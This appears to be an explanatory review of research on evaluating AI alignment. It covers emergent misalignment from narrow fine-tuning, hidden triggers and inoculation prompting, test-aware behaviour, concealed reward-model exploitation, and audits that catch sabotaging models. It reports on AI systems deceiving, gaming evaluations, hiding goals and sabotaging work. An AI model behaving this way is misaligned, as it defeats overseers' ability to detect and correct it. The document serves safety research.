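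Later work disagrees about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It also reports that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 per cent of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a network that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and they didn't find one. The two results are compatible, since stopping training early usually leaves a network fitting the data less closely. Together they suggest that training may favour broad misbehaviour over other outcomes once the fit is close enough.

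Some of the measurements are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the data. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the grader, usually another language model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that these rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different grader or threshold. It also describes the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

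### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Developers rarely train on bad data alone. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each, both in the usual way and with a cue from the training data. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

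| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

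The last row shows that the legitimate request in the original control had tied GPT-4.1's misalignment to prompts that mention teaching, rather than preventing it as it had appeared to. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect. The third row is more encouraging, because enough good training afterwards removed nearly all of the misalignment, even when the cue was present.

Another of their datasets consisted of recipes, in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was harmless. When 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Finding none in 800 answers puts the upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers at about 0.4 per cent, but only for those eight questions in that wording. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

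### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, they might train a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The answers in the training data stay the same, but the model is much less likely to misbehave in ordinary use than if it had been trained without the instruction.

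Gradient descent offers a partial explanation. In the simplest case, the slope that moves the weights is the probability of the recorded answer minus one. If the model would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time without the instruction, the slope is −0.99. If the instruction alone raises that probability to 90 per cent, the slope is only −0.1, so training has much less to change. Tan and colleagues give a similar account in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), where only instructions with an appropriate meaning worked. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), derive the rule that, before training, the instruction should bring out as much of the unwanted behaviour as possible and as little as possible of the behaviour developers want the model to learn.

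Tan and colleagues also noticed that a model may learn to misbehave only when a suitable cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues found that the cue can be harmless in itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format. The answers to those 90 questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked for their name in the same format, models without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

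The researchers then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, seven of these called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0 to 90 per cent depending on the random seed. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. After training with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so these results may not be typical.

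Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to how developers use the method in reinforcement learning, reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. Similar but harmless instructions no longer had any effect on GPT-4.1 once it had trained on its own answers.

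A newer variant uses an invented token in the training instructions instead of ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that one such model had a misalignment score of 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. A safety test might well mention a simulation or a sandbox, so a test could also make a model look worse than it is in use.

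### Tests that models recognise

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts a finding from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The audit may therefore have sampled different behaviour from what people will meet in use. More tests can't separate the effect of being tested from the effects of other features, because the model is being tested in every case.

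The direction of the effect varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in one environment where they could cheat. When a line added to the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 per cent of the others. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the episodes that look like tests may differ in other ways.

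*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. It studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test didn't significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the direction of the change depended on whether the description was correct. The same effect may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

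Testers can try to make their cases harder to recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models identify a given test. Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations raised suspicion about as often as real ones, which is another reason to draw tests from real use.

### Training data, checkpoints and seeds

Knowing what was in the training data can make behavioural tests much more efficient. A tester who knows about the poisonous fish recipes would think to ask about fishing, which others would have little reason to do. When GPT-4o was trained on Dubiński and colleagues' 20 per cent mixture, 22.3 per cent of its answers to prompts with the Python cue were misaligned, so a dozen such answers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

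But the data alone don't determine the behaviour. Most of the open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not become consistently misaligned after narrow training. Developers who save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, can see when its behaviour changes. If misalignment appears only after the model has learned its task, then learning the task didn't require it, and an earlier checkpoint may be good enough. Customers can't make this comparison if a company lets them fine-tune a model but doesn't give them access to its checkpoints.

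Training a model several times with different random seeds shows how much of its behaviour the data and method leave to chance. When results range from 0 to 90 per cent, a good result from one model is weak evidence about the next. Models trained with different seeds can also share the same wrong behaviour, as McCoy and colleagues' networks did on passive sentences. For the largest models, developers can usually afford to train with many seeds only in fine-tuning.

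### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. To find out which evidence helps in practice, they had four teams investigate the model with different access to its weights and training data. Anthropic later used methods from this experiment in its own audits.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases. The model exploited those five as well, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained to exploit. Finally,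 they trained it not to reveal any of this.

Questioning the finished model almost never revealed its secret, even when the automated questioner already knew it. When Marks and colleagues had the original model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, it mentioned the biases in 11.4 per cent of attempts. The same technique failed on the replica. An audit method that works on one model may therefore fail on another that behaves in much the same way.

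Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But they already knew what the model was hiding, and they found the feature by looking at prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical writing, including chemical terms. They don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the secret.

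### Auditing many models at once

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

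| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Another model that writes varied openings for plain text to be continued | 58.0% |
| Another model that writes varied prompts for imitating the user | 53.2% |
| Another model that writes varied beginnings for the answers | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

All of these tools were used in addition to ordinary conversation. The best ones used only the models' outputs. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but gave little or no help on the harder ones. The advantage of the best output-based tools was also much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had received the stronger training against confession.

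This doesn't show that internal evidence is less informative in itself. *AuditBench* also found that tools could produce useful clues that the agent failed to use, either because it rarely called the tools or because it couldn't tell the clues from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. A skilled person or a stronger model might get more out of the same tools.

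Human review was decisive in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs.

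In its own summary and scores, the agent identified only one of them. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the others average 2, the overall average is only 2.08. To find rare and serious failures, someone has to read the worst transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues made the test easier by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to behave well in tests. But even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the test harder. The experiment shows that varied behavioural tests can catch open sabotage without examining a model's internal activity. It doesn't show how well such tests would work against a model that hides its sabotage.

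### Several explanations for one network

Internal evidence is most useful when it separates models that behave identically in every available test. Li and colleagues could often tell from a network's internal activity whether it would count brackets or check their nesting on new strings. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results are statistical, and researchers could establish them only by observing the later behaviour of many models or by examining many later answers.

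Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain step by step how a network computes its outputs. As with fits to behaviour, several explanations may match the same network. For example, a small network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Its first internal unit adds the inputs, its second is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, and the output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's.

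| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are on and resets a count of two to zero. Another is that the first unit adds two yes-or-no answers, "at least one is on" and "all are on", and that the output subtracts the second answer twice. Both match every number in the table. Changing the network's internal activity doesn't help to choose between them either. For example, both correctly predict that forcing the second unit to 0 when both inputs are on gives an output of 2. But they suggest different results for a network enlarged to three inputs. With all three on, a counting unit would reach 3, while a unit that adds the two answers would still be at 2.

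Probes have a related weakness, because finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, probes recovered most of both the force and the shape of the ellipse from each of Liu and colleagues' orbit networks.

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by using them to predict unobserved behaviour and then testing the predictions. An explanation that repeatedly predicts surprising behaviour deserves more trust than one that only describes known cases. But internal evidence then depends on behavioural tests and shares their limits. If researchers can't safely observe a model in some situation, they can't check whether a feature labelled "deception" still means the same thing in that situation as it did elsewhere. *An Emergent Mirage*, for example, found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

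### What a record of behaviour rules out

People judge one another almost entirely by behaviour. Carlsmith points out that he can be confident his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. Psychologists can observe little of how a person's brain works, and their experiments on people are slow and expensive. But researchers can test an AI system on a vast number of prompts, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests at every stage of training. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions of great trust.

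A record like this can rule out many hypotheses about a system. Suppose an assistant sabotages 1 per cent of coding tasks, chosen at random. A reviewer who misses nothing would have about a one in 12 trillion chance of finding no sabotage in 3,000 tasks. Varied tests also count against the hypothesis that something particular triggers sabotage, such as a long task, a task about AI or an insult, as long as the tests include enough of each. A long record of use adds combinations of circumstances that no tester thought of, and monitoring can pick up failures too rare for any test before release to find.

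An assistant that would sabotage its work only after an event that has never happened would have the same clean record as an honest one. The record therefore doesn't make this kind of sabotage less likely relative to honest behaviour. Its probability depends on how readily training produces such an assistant, which was the subject of the dispute over counting arguments. For most everyday uses, a developer can reasonably give little weight to a very specific trigger that nothing in the training data suggests. The developer has more reason to take such a trigger seriously when the system could gain from behaving differently in tests, or when a single failure would be catastrophic.

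Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Carlsmith thinks that studying behaviour, along with better access to what happens inside AI systems, could help a lot. But developers can't give a system a real chance to do irreversible harm to see what it does. He regards it as an open question what it would take to infer that behaviour reliably from safer cases.
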